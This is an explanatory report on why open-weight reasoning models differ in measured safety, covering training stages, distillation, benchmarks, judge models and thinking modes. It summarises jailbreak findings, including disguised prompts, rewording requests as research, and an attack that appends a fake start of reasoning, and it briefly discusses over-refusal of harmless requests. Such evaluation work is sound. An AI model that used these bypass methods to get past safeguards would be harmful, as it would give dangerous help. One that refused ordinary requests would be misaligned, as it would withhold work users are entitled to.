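# Why Open Reasoning Models Differ in Safety: Tracing the Gaps to Post-Training Choices

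## How open reasoning models are trained and what needs explaining

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it gives its final answer. It is open-weight if its developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Well-known examples of open-weight reasoning models are DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3. Developers usually release these models in families, with several sizes under one name. Most developers train them to decline requests that would help someone do harm, but how often the models decline varies greatly between families.

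*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) compares the K2-Horizon models, from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The models ran as software agents on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same automated judge. When a user openly asked for something malicious on a computer's file system, GLM-5.2 fully refused 85.0% of the time, and the largest K2-Horizon model did so 30.0% of the time. Each figure is based on so few tasks that a single one moves it by several points, but one or two tasks could not close a 55-point gap. GLM-5.2 refused only one of the 57 harmless tasks in the suite, so its score did not come from refusing everything.

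Model size alone is unlikely to explain a gap like this. The K2 Team tested all six sizes of K2-Horizon, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, and concluded that safety in agent tasks is "a recipe property rather than a scale property". On requests to run malicious code, for example, the 32-billion-parameter model withheld usable help 30.8% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the far larger flagship. The evidence is a little weaker because the team also adjusted its post-training to each size, but it still points towards the training recipe, which has many steps.

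### From raw text to a model that answers

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words) and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 14.8 trillion tokens for the model underneath DeepSeek-R1. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not been trained in how to treat a user's request. A developer can work on safety at this stage by removing hazardous documents from the text. The text may also contain refusals that the developer did not plan to include. DeepSeek-AI noticed that its crawled web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and some of those answers were probably refusals.

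Post-training here means all training after general pretraining. Each stage starts from a saved state of the model, called the starting checkpoint, which may be a base model or a chat model that already refuses some requests. Developers often publish both. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) sorts 23 open-weight models this way and adds a separate class for safeguard models, which only moderate content. Alibaba's examples of the three kinds are Qwen3-8B-Base (base), Qwen3-8B (chat) and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (safeguard). A developer who begins reasoning training from a chat model starts with whatever refusals that model has, but has to train them in when starting from a base model.

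In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts and example responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. The developer can teach safety by including harmful requests paired with refusals, but training runs just as smoothly without them. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on 804,745 examples, about three quarters of them mathematics and code. The published breakdown has a general category of 177,812 examples but no safety category. The general category could still include refusals, because it reuses part of an earlier DeepSeek chat model's training set, which may well have contained some.

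In preference training, the developer takes two responses to the same prompt, marks one as better, and adjusts the model to make that response more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the common method. When the prompt is a harmful request and the preferred response is a refusal, this is safety training. Preference training also has other uses. For example, the K2 Team finishes two of its smaller models with a short preference stage meant to stop them from repeating themselves in loops.

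### Reinforcement learning by comparison within a group

Most of what distinguishes a reasoning model comes from reinforcement learning, either directly or through imitation of a model trained that way. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a scoring method but no example answers. The model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. When a program can check the answers, as with mathematics problems or code with tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

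DeepSeek-AI used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the current model writes a group of answers, sixteen in DeepSeek's runs. On a mathematics problem, an answer that matches the reference solution earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. (A separate reward covers the format of the response.) The algorithm then turns each reward into an advantage:

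advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are correct. The group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all sixteen are correct or all are wrong, no answer is above or below the average, so the question contributes nothing to this part of the update.

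The training algorithm limits how fast the model changes in two ways. It caps how much credit it gives for a change in an answer's probability within one update, and it adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slows the drift but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. DeepSeek-AI used this method to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model, from a base model with rewards for correctness and format alone. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

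That calculation does not take harm into account. If two versions of a model solve the same mathematics problems equally well, they earn the same expected reward on every problem, even if one would explain how to make a nerve agent and the other would decline. The reward therefore provides no basis for favouring either version. If anything, training slightly discourages refusal, because a refusal on a task with a checkable answer scores 0, like any other wrong answer. Training on this reward can still change how a model handles harmful requests, because the same parameters produce its mathematics answers and its responses to those requests. But any such change is a side effect, and neither its size nor its direction can be determined from the formula.

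To increase refusals deliberately, the developer has to add harmful requests to the prompts and use a harmlessness reward, which scores responses for safety, usually with a separately trained reward model. The arithmetic stays the same, with safe responses now scoring above the group average and unsafe ones below it. Developers differ in how much they train for safety this way. DeepSeek-AI used a safety reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. It merged them into one model, did a final round of supervised fine-tuning to close remaining gaps, and then checked safety. None of the five specialists was for safety, although the team refers elsewhere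 to the model's "chat-level refusal training".

### Distillation and deployment

Large reasoning models are expensive to run, so developers often transfer their abilities to smaller ones through distillation. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate responses written by a stronger one (the teacher). DeepSeek-AI made six smaller models this way from the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for DeepSeek-R1. Five started from base models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and one started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already post-trained.

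The student can copy only what the examples show. If a teacher refuses harmful requests but the developer collects its answers to mathematics problems, the examples will contain few refusals. The developer can add the teacher's refusals to the examples or give the student separate safety training afterwards. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) found no documented safety training for two of DeepSeek's distilled models, though their teacher had received some. It also notes that the student models went through no reinforcement learning.

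Finally, the model goes into service, often with external safeguards. A guard model is a separate model that classifies requests or responses as safe or unsafe, and a keyword list can do the same more crudely. According to DeepSeek-AI, software on its own service first compares each user's message with a list of sensitive terms. If there is a match, it sends the conversation and a set of written safety standards to another DeepSeek model, and the system withdraws the reply depending on that model's verdict. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 35.0 for safety without this system and 89.3 with it. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without this system and would have to build their own filter, as DeepSeek-AI recommends.

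### Four candidate explanations and two rivals

A safety gap between model families could come from any of four parts of the pipeline. The first is the starting checkpoint, since a family may refuse less because its reasoning training began from a model that had never learned to refuse. The second is the supervised data, which may contain many examples of safe responses or hardly any. The third is the reinforcement learning stage, which can include a harmlessness reward or reward only correct answers. The fourth is a guard model, which is separate from the weights and may have been used when testing one model but not the other. Researchers can rule out this last explanation if they run both sets of weights on their own machines without a guard model, but they need to consider it whenever they access a model through its developer's service.

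Two further explanations compete with all four. The simpler one is that the gap comes from the choice of test. K2-Horizon and GLM-5.2 are 55 points apart on malicious file-system tasks but within 1.4 points of each other when the request is for general malicious help in plain language. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 9,415 Chinese queries to four open models from four Chinese developers. When the queries were plainly worded, the share of responses labelled unsafe ranged from 0.93% to 3.35% across the models. When the researchers disguised the queries, for instance with altered characters or hidden messages, the range was 11.68% to 30.05%. The gap between the best and worst model was therefore about 2 points on plain queries and about 18 on disguised ones, with no change in the models' training. The choice matters even among direct tests. *aiXamine*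 (2026) reports near-perfect scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on several safety tests and a marked gap on two others.

The other rival explanation is a developer's general investment in safety. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) place gpt-oss among the safest of thirteen open families and DeepSeek's distilled models among the weakest. They suggest that such disparities may reflect how much each institution invests in safety research and how mature its training pipeline is. This is plausible, and it makes it hard to attribute the differences to any one training step. A company with a large safety team will probably write better refusal examples, train a better reward model, test more before release and fix the problems it finds. Investment affects a model only through such choices, many of which are unpublished. So when a family trained with a harmlessness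 reward is safer than one trained without it, the reward may be the cause, or the developer may have been more careful at every step, including those it didn't publish.

### What a causal claim asserts

Claiming that a training choice caused a safety score means claiming that the score would have been different had the developer changed only that choice. For example, one might claim that the largest K2-Horizon model would have refused far more than 30.0% of the malicious file-system requests if the team had added refusals of such requests to its final round of fine-tuning and changed nothing else. To check this, we would need to compare K2-Horizon with a second version trained with only that change, but nobody has trained one. GLM-5.2 is a poor substitute because it has a different base model, data, rewards and developer. Each of these differences is a possible confounder, which is a factor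 that varies together with the supposed cause and could itself produce the effect.

Yamaguchi and colleagues gave a mix of harmful and borderline prompts to several open models and scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full, specific compliance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.228, and DeepSeek's two distilled models averaged 0.621 and 0.645. OpenAI had trained its model to recall written safety policies and reason about them, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with a judge that took safety into account. The distilled models have no documented safety training. Safety training very likely explains some of the difference in scores, but the gpt-oss model also began from another checkpoint, learned to reason by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, and is more than twice the size. The researchers give a similar warning about a related contrast in where the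 decision to refuse forms within the reasoning. They cannot attribute that contrast to the training method alone because the models differ in size.

Experiments that train one checkpoint twice and change a single ingredient come much closer to supplying the missing comparison model. Even then, the effect of one choice may depend on the others. Suppose a developer adds a pass-or-fail harmlessness reward to a model that complies with every harmful request. All sixteen responses sampled for a prompt fail, so none scores above the group average and the reward has no effect. If the developer instead adds the same reward to a checkpoint that already refuses one time in four, a typical group contains refusals to reinforce. An effect that researchers measure in one recipe may therefore be much larger or smaller in another.

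## How large the measured gaps are and how much depends on the test

In January 2026, Li and colleagues at Huawei published a comparison of 32 open models from thirteen families. The models range from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and came out between September 2023 and December 2025. The researchers ran all 32 on their own machines, so no developer's external safeguards could affect the scores. They used about 22,000 harmful prompts from five public datasets, and many of the prompts disguise the request. For each model, they calculated an attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response.

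OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families tested. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, DeepSeek's distilled models and the older Mistral v0.3 were the weakest. The safest single model was gpt-oss-20b, whose average attack success rate was up to 55 points lower than that of models such as Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. Newer models were not always safer. Seed-OSS, Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and Huawei's openPangu-Embedded-7B all appeared in the second half of 2025 but scored worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had released more than a year before. openPangu's poor score is also some evidence that the team did not tilt the comparison towards Huawei, its employer.

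Some trends within companies fit Li and colleagues' suggestion that such disparities reflect how much institutions invest in safety. Qwen3-Next did much better than the Qwen3 models from a few months earlier, and a Mistral model from December 2025 scored 40.2 points better than the one from 2023. But Li and colleagues didn't measure staff, spending or safety data. They inferred investment from the scores it is supposed to explain, so the inference depends on how reliable those scores are.

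### Newer models and other tests

The K2 Team's agent tests compare models from 2026. The 55-point gap between K2-Horizon and GLM-5.2 came from a single category of task. Across all 194 tasks in which a user openly asked for something malicious, *K2-Horizon* reports full-refusal rates of 71.6% for GLM-5.2, 69.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58.2% for K2-Horizon. With 194 tasks, two equally safe models could easily differ by 9 points by chance. The results therefore separate the top two models from the bottom two, but only narrowly, and don't show which model in each pair is safer. GLM-5.2's high refusal rate is consistent with an assessment by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, which found the model potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models.

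The order is different on cyber-security. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tested ten models on 1,290 tasks of varying risk. GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. Five of the seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a vulnerability, including the lower-risk ones. The three open families hardly differ here because none of them refuses much. Their developers may have decided to treat these tasks as legitimate security work, in which case the low counts are little evidence of how well the refusal training worked.

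A test can also be too easy to reveal a gap. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, collected scores from a standard suite of safety tests. On HarmBench, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.47 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66, where 1 is the best possible score. On SimpleSafetyTests, another test in the suite, the same two models scored 0.98 and 0.99.

The reason a user gives for a request can matter more than the differences between many model families. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 pilot study by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. When the researchers kept the technical content of a request the same but changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's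 MiniMax close behind. The researchers collected only about 90 responses per model, too few to settle a close ranking, but they measured the effect of the stated purpose across all models' responses combined.

### A ranking by worst case

To put 32 models in order, Li and colleagues had to turn many results into one number. They ran each dataset with its original prompts and again with four added attacks, two milder and two much stronger. They then kept only the worst result for each dataset:

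model's score = average over the five datasets of (highest attack success rate in any setting)

Ranking models by their highest attack success rate makes sense because someone who wants harmful help will use whichever attack works, and nobody can stop them from trying every attack on weights they have downloaded. But this choice strongly affects the ranking because the attacks differ so much in strength. With thinking off, the milder kind raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 points and the stronger kind by 41.4. With thinking on, the increases were 2.8 and 34.6 points. The highest rate therefore nearly always came from the stronger kind, so the ranking mostly reflects resistance to one family of attacks.

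This counts against models that reliably refuse direct harmful requests but comply under strong attacks. The clearest case is Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, whose attack success rate rose from 0.6% without an added attack to 96.5% under the strongest one. Seed-OSS ranks among the three weakest families, but a test of direct requests alone might have placed it among the safest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from Moonshot, shows the same pattern. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a FAR.AI report, found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but refused adversarial ones much less reliably.

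A worst-case rule can even reverse the order of two models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) reworded the same harmful requests in twenty styles. On the original wording, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fulfilled 13.1% of requests and VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model from Weibo, fulfilled 38.5%. Under the style that worked best on each model, Qwen fulfilled 91.5% and VibeThinker 58.8%. Which model is safer depends on whether we care about the typical request or the most effective one. The distinction also matters for tracing causes. If a developer's refusal examples cut unsafe responses to ordinary requests from 20% to 2% but left the worst case at 90%, a worst-case ranking would not reflect the improvement.

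The same rule works against hybrid models, which can run with thinking on or off. Li and colleagues tested these in both modes, so they had about twice as many settings as models with one mode. An extra setting can raise a model's highest attack success rate but can't lower it. On AdvBench, one of the five datasets, gpt-oss-120b had a rate of 0% with thinking on under the strongest attack and 35.2% with thinking off, and the higher figure counts. OpenAI does not offer a simple off switch for gpt-oss, so the researchers approximated one. Qwen3, GLM-4.5-Air, Seed-OSS and openPangu were also tested in both modes. Qwen3-Next was not, because Alibaba released separate thinking and non-thinking versions. Some of its apparent improvement over Qwen3 may therefore come from having fewer tests, while gpt-oss ranked first despite having more.

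The final average also affects the gaps because it gives all five datasets equal weight, although HarmBench has 200 prompts and StrongReject has 11,573. Each HarmBench prompt therefore counts about 58 times as much as a StrongReject prompt. This favors model families that do well on the three small datasets over families whose strength is resisting the many disguised prompts in the two large ones.

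### Counting the reasoning as well as the answer

Li and colleagues called a response safe only if both the reasoning and the final answer were safe. Anyone running an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so usable instructions there are a hazard even when the final answer is a refusal. But this rule gives a reasoning model two chances to fail, while an ordinary chat model has only one. It therefore lowers reasoning models in the ranking, especially those that explore a harmful request at length before declining it.

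The researchers published separate figures for nine models on SorryBench, a dataset of 9,236 prompts. The table gives the attack success rate against each model with thinking on, under the more intense version of each kind of attack.

| Model | Milder attack, answer only | Milder attack, answer or reasoning | Stronger attack, answer only | Stronger attack, answer or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
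| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 4.23% | 5.77% | 7.41% | 10.48% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 1.56% | 1.97% | 8.43% | 15.20% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.22% | 16.76% | 13.65% | 34.95% |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B-v1.1 | 7.60% | 10.65% | 22.92% | 36.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.55% | 16.07% | 17.81% | 36.49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 7.48% | 9.04% | 22.47% | 37.25% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 10.35% | 12.88% | 20.11% | 39.00% |
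| Qwen3-32B | 14.10% | 22.54% | 16.61% | 39.14% |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 8.34% | 10.36% | 20.10% | 43.79% |

In the last column, which is the closest to the published ranking, the models are up to 33 points apart. If we count only answers, the largest gap under the same attack is less than 16 points, and the order changes. Seed-OSS moves from last place to sixth and Qwen3-32B from eighth to fourth, while openPangu drops from fourth to last. Under the milder attack, Qwen3-32B ranks last of the nine by either count, and the distilled DeepSeek model ranks third. The models in the first two rows are the two safest in every column, though they swap places under the milder attack. Both are thinking models that Alibaba released in the second half of 2025, and they are well ahead of the older Qwen3 models in every column.

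Reasoning models sometimes run out of their allotted length before giving an answer, and the measured unsafe rate depends on how those missing answers are counted. Latif and colleagues obtained final answers from VibeThinker-3B on only 63.8% of the prompts in AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe, but counting the missing ones as safe would have lowered the rate to 11.7%. Li and colleagues cut responses off at 8,192 tokens. The effect is probably small because most replies to harmful requests are much shorter, but any advantage would go to the models that think longest.

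### The judge

Because people can't read millions of responses, Li and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, to decide which ones were unsafe, taking a majority vote of nine classifications for each response. Voting greatly reduces random error. If the guard model wrongly flags a piece of text 10% of the time, a majority of nine independent votes will wrongly flag it less than once in a thousand. But if the model is wrong about a text more often than it is right, voting increases the error, so a 60% error rate becomes about 73%.

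Li and colleagues found some evidence of such a bias. Qwen3Guard tends slightly to flag reasoning that discusses a harmful scenario, even when the model then refuses. This adds to the penalty on reasoning models, and it probably counts against gpt-oss in particular, because OpenAI trained those models to go over the relevant policy before refusing. In their example, gpt-oss-20b refused to help spread fake news, but the guard model labelled its reasoning safe only about 80% of the time.

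The opposite worry is that the judge, Qwen3Guard, favoured Qwen models, since Alibaba made both. Other developers' models do seem to favour their relatives. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) describes an audit of 150 responses in which a Gemini judge rated 26.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18.0% of them safe. Both judges rated 40.0% of Claude's responses safe. The eight-point gap on Gemini amounts to at most 12 responses, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A similar bias in Qwen3Guard would raise Qwen3-Next's score, but it could not explain why gpt-oss came first or why the older Qwen3 models did poorly. Li and colleagues also tried general-purpose models as judges and found them more consistent, but these were Qwen3 models too, so they could not be used to check for favouritism.

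Judges also differ in what they count as unsafe. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used a Qwen judge and then Meta's Llama Guard on the same 5,040 responses from six models. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was moderate for one model (0.417, where 1 is perfect) and worse than chance for another (−0.243). Llama Guard sometimes flagged a refusal as unsafe only because it named the harmful topic. Under the Qwen judge, model families differed in how they reacted to prompts that look like tests, but most of those differences faded under Llama Guard.

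Borderline responses cause most of the instability in rankings. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared a GPT judge with a Llama judge on HarmBench responses from sixteen small models, using the labels safe, ambiguous and unsafe. The judges gave the same label 75% of the time. In 4% of cases one judge chose "safe" and the other "unsafe", and in the remaining 21% one of them chose "ambiguous". These borderline cases were enough to make the ranking unstable. The range of places a model could occupy averaged 7.44 under the GPT judge and 4.50 under the Llama judge.

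Large differences between models are more likely to persist when the test changes. Latif and colleagues scored SorryBench answers with Claude Haiku 4.5 and again with the benchmark's own judge, which was much stricter. The change of judge widened the gap between Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and VibeThinker-3B from 2.2 points to 10.3, and moved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from slightly behind three leading closed models to ahead of all three. But the four open models that both judges scored stayed in the same order, and VibeThinker-1.5B was far behind the rest both times, at 53.6% and 83.0%.

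### Switching thinking on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with written reasoning (thinking mode) on or off with the same weights, so comparing the two modes shows how much a score can change without any training. Latif and colleagues gave the same 1,636 prompts to four sizes of Qwen3 in each mode and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge one response per prompt. The last three columns of the table compare the two modes on the same prompts, so the differences shown there can differ slightly from the gap between the first two figures.

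| Qwen3 size | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Difference in answers (95% interval) | p-value | Difference counting reasoning too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 (3.9 to 8.4) | < 0.001 | +10.0 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 (7.1 to 11.4) | < 0.001 | +13.4 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 (1.5 to 4.9) | < 0.001 | +6.5 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 (0.1 to 3.4) | 0.0535 | +5.2 |

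Turning thinking on made answers clearly less safe at the three smaller sizes. The result for the 8B model is less certain, with a net difference of 28 prompts out of 1,626. The p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, although the interval lies just above zero. Any effect on the 8B model's answers is probably no larger than 3 or 4 points. When the researchers also counted unsafe reasoning, the increase in unsafe responses was significant at every size. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because a model with thinking off has no reasoning to count.

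Larger models do not all react to thinking in the same way. On SorryBench without an added attack, Li and colleagues found that thinking tripled the unsafe rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, from 7.03% to 21.88%, but lowered that of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air from 14.92% to 12.31%. Qwen3-32B's unsafe rate is therefore about 8 points lower than GLM-4.5-Air's with thinking off, but about 10 points higher with thinking on. A researcher who tested only one mode could report either gap as a difference between model families, and then look for a training choice to explain it.

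Much of the tripling comes from the counting rule. If we count only final answers, thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's rate, from 7.03% to 13.30%, and lowered GLM-4.5-Air's from 14.92% to 9.12%, a larger drop than under the study's own rule. Averaged over the four hybrid models with published figures, thinking added 7.0 points under the study's rule and 1.5 points for final answers alone. The counting rule can't be the whole explanation, because even for final answers alone, Qwen3-32B has a lower rate than GLM-4.5-Air without thinking and a higher rate with it.

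Thinking is not always harmful under attack. Across all 32 models, those running with thinking had an average attack success rate 5.8 points lower under the strongest attack. Li and colleagues suggest that a model can notice during its reasoning that something is wrong and recover. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this happens often. The study trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open-weight models at the first token of their reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Most of the decision therefore seems to be made before the model starts reasoning. Thinking mode could still affect that decision, since switching the mode changes the text that the model receives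 before its first token.

Measured safety can also depend on the sampling temperature, the interface and the answer format. Li and colleagues used each developer's recommended temperature, which controls how random the output is and was 1.1 for Seed-OSS and 0.6 for Qwen3-Next's thinking model. Latif and colleagues found that temperature had little effect up to 1.0 in one OLMo 3 model, but at 1.3 unsafe answers on SorryBench roughly doubled, to 8.3%. In a separate test of DeepSeek V3.2 through the company's own service, Li and colleagues measured an unsafe rate of 1.73% on AdvBench through one interface and 40.58% through another, with no attack in either case. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test.

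### How much of the spread survives

The first-place ranking of gpt-oss is the best supported. It came first even though the researchers tested it in extra settings, counted its reasoning against it and used another company's judge. It also leads DeepSeek's distilled models in the graded scores from Yamaguchi and colleagues, who used different prompts. However, the ranking measures only unsafe responses, so a model that refused everything would come first, and gpt-oss refuses more than most. *aiXamine* found notably low scores for both gpt-oss models on one test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, though they did well on three others. On 100,000 ordinary prompts, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found refusal rates of 1.7% to 2.6% for Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models and 4.3% for gpt-oss-120b. A difference of 2 or 3 points on everyday requests is far too small to account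 for a lead of tens of points on harmful ones, but some of that lead may still come from greater caution with borderline requests.

The advantage of Alibaba's two newer thinking models over the older Qwen3 models is also fairly well supported, at least on SorryBench. It holds for both kinds of attack, with and without the reasoning, and any favourable bias in the judge's scores should affect both generations alike.

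The other seven models in the SorryBench table, from five developers, fall in the middle, and their order mostly changes with the test. Under the study's own rule, they are within 9 points of one another on the stronger attack and 14 on the milder one. When only the answers are scored, they are within 9 and 7 points, and the order changes from column to column. Turning on thinking moved Qwen3-32B's score for answers by 6 points without changing its weights. Gaps of that size between families depend too much on the test to need an explanation in terms of training, unless they persist across modes, judges and kinds of request. Gaps of tens of points, such as the one between gpt-oss and DeepSeek's distilled models, do need such an explanation, as do gaps that appear consistently between two generations from the same developer.

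## Starting checkpoints, distillation and the effect of reasoning data

DeepSeek's distilled models were among the weakest on safety in two separate studies, and the likely reason depends on each model's starting checkpoint. If an unsafe model started from a base model, which had no trained refusals to lose, the distillation examples probably lacked something needed for safety. If it started from a chat model, training on reasoning data probably eroded its existing refusals.

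The two cases are easy to confuse because many papers use "base model" for any starting checkpoint, even a chat model. "Parent" is a less ambiguous term for the model a student started from.

### The parents of DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek published a list of parents with *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Distilled model | Parent | Type of parent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base |
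| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat |

Only the 70B model could have lost refusal behavior during distillation, because only its parent had refusal training. Comparing one of the other five with a chat model from the same family, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows how the effects of DeepSeek's examples compare with those of Meta's or Alibaba's own post-training, but it doesn't show a loss. Comparing these five with their actual parents is also of little use, because a base model may respond to a harmful request by continuing the text, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

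Some later sources name different parents than DeepSeek does. NVIDIA gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the parent of the 8B model. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, trace DeepSeek's Qwen students to Qwen2.5-Instruct, a chat model. DeepSeek's own list is better evidence because DeepSeek did the training, and Yamaguchi and colleagues name the same parents as DeepSeek for the 7B and 8B models. The difference matters when a study reports how safe a model was before its reasoning training. Yong and Bach give an attack success rate below 5% for the parent of every model they tested. For DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students, that figure probably comes from a chat model that they were not trained from.

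### Refusals before and after

The cleanest evidence of safety erosion comes from two projects outside DeepSeek that fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the training data for one of them, OpenThinker, as 114,000 questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1. About 89,000 are mathematics, 20,000 are code, and the rest are science and puzzles. The other project, s1.1, used only about 1,000 examples of science, mathematics and puzzles. Neither project aimed to teach anything about harmful requests.

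*Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared these models and DeepSeek's 70B student with their parent models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused, as judged by GPT-4o. The StrongReject requests are plainly worded, while the WildJailbreak requests are disguised. For the "reasoning skipped" column, the researchers closed the reasoning section before the model could write in it.

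| Parent and student | StrongReject, parent | StrongReject, student | StrongReject, student with reasoning skipped | WildJailbreak, parent | WildJailbreak, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OpenThinker-7B | 95.21 | 37.29 | 79.79 | 10.70 | 12.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, OpenThinker-32B | 95.00 | 46.04 | 88.54 | 13.30 | 5.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1-32B | 95.00 | 49.38 | 64.79 | 13.30 | 4.90 |
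| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.63 | 89.17 | 99.17 | 19.50 | 28.25 |

On plain requests, the three Qwen students lost about half their refusals or more. The amount of reasoning data seems to have mattered little. A thousand examples were enough to cause most of the loss in s1.1-32B, and OpenThinker-32B, which has the same parent but was trained on about a hundred times as much data, ended up only 3 points apart from it.

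DeepSeek's 70B student lost only 6.5 points, even though it trained on about 800,000 examples. One likely reason is that the general part of its training data may have included some refusals. But the model is also larger than the others and has a different parent, so we can't be sure the data made the difference.

The parents refused no more than a fifth of disguised requests, so there were few refusals to lose. The Qwen students' refusal rates were within a few points of their parents', some higher and some lower, and DeepSeek's 70B student refused more than its parent. Erosion is therefore mainly a problem with plain requests, which the parents had handled well.

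*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) compared the same 70B student with Llama 3.3 on four other sets of harmful tasks. The largest, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The share of safe responses on it fell from 52.9% for Llama to 46.0% for the student, close to the drop Zhao and colleagues measured. On 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, the share fell much further, from 70.4% to 43.2%. On cyberattack tasks it fell from 27.1% to 22.3%, but with 377 prompts a difference of that size could be chance. In simulated phishing there was little room for a drop, because Llama behaved safely in only 4% of conversations and the student in none.

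The losses also varied across AIR-Bench categories. The student did more than 20 points worse than Llama 3.3 on security risks and some other categories, but 11 points better on hateful and toxic content. Distillation therefore changed which kinds of requests the model refused, as well as how many.

### The Llama comparison with the wrong parent

Li and colleagues, the Huawei team that compared 32 models, report the sharpest increase after distillation, with the 70B model's attack success rate on AdvBench rising from 7.9% to 58.6%. Both rates were measured with an attack added to the requests. The attack, one of the study's milder kind, appends to the user's request a sentence written like the start of a reasoning model's thinking, such as "Okay, I need to come up with strategies to" followed by the harmful act.

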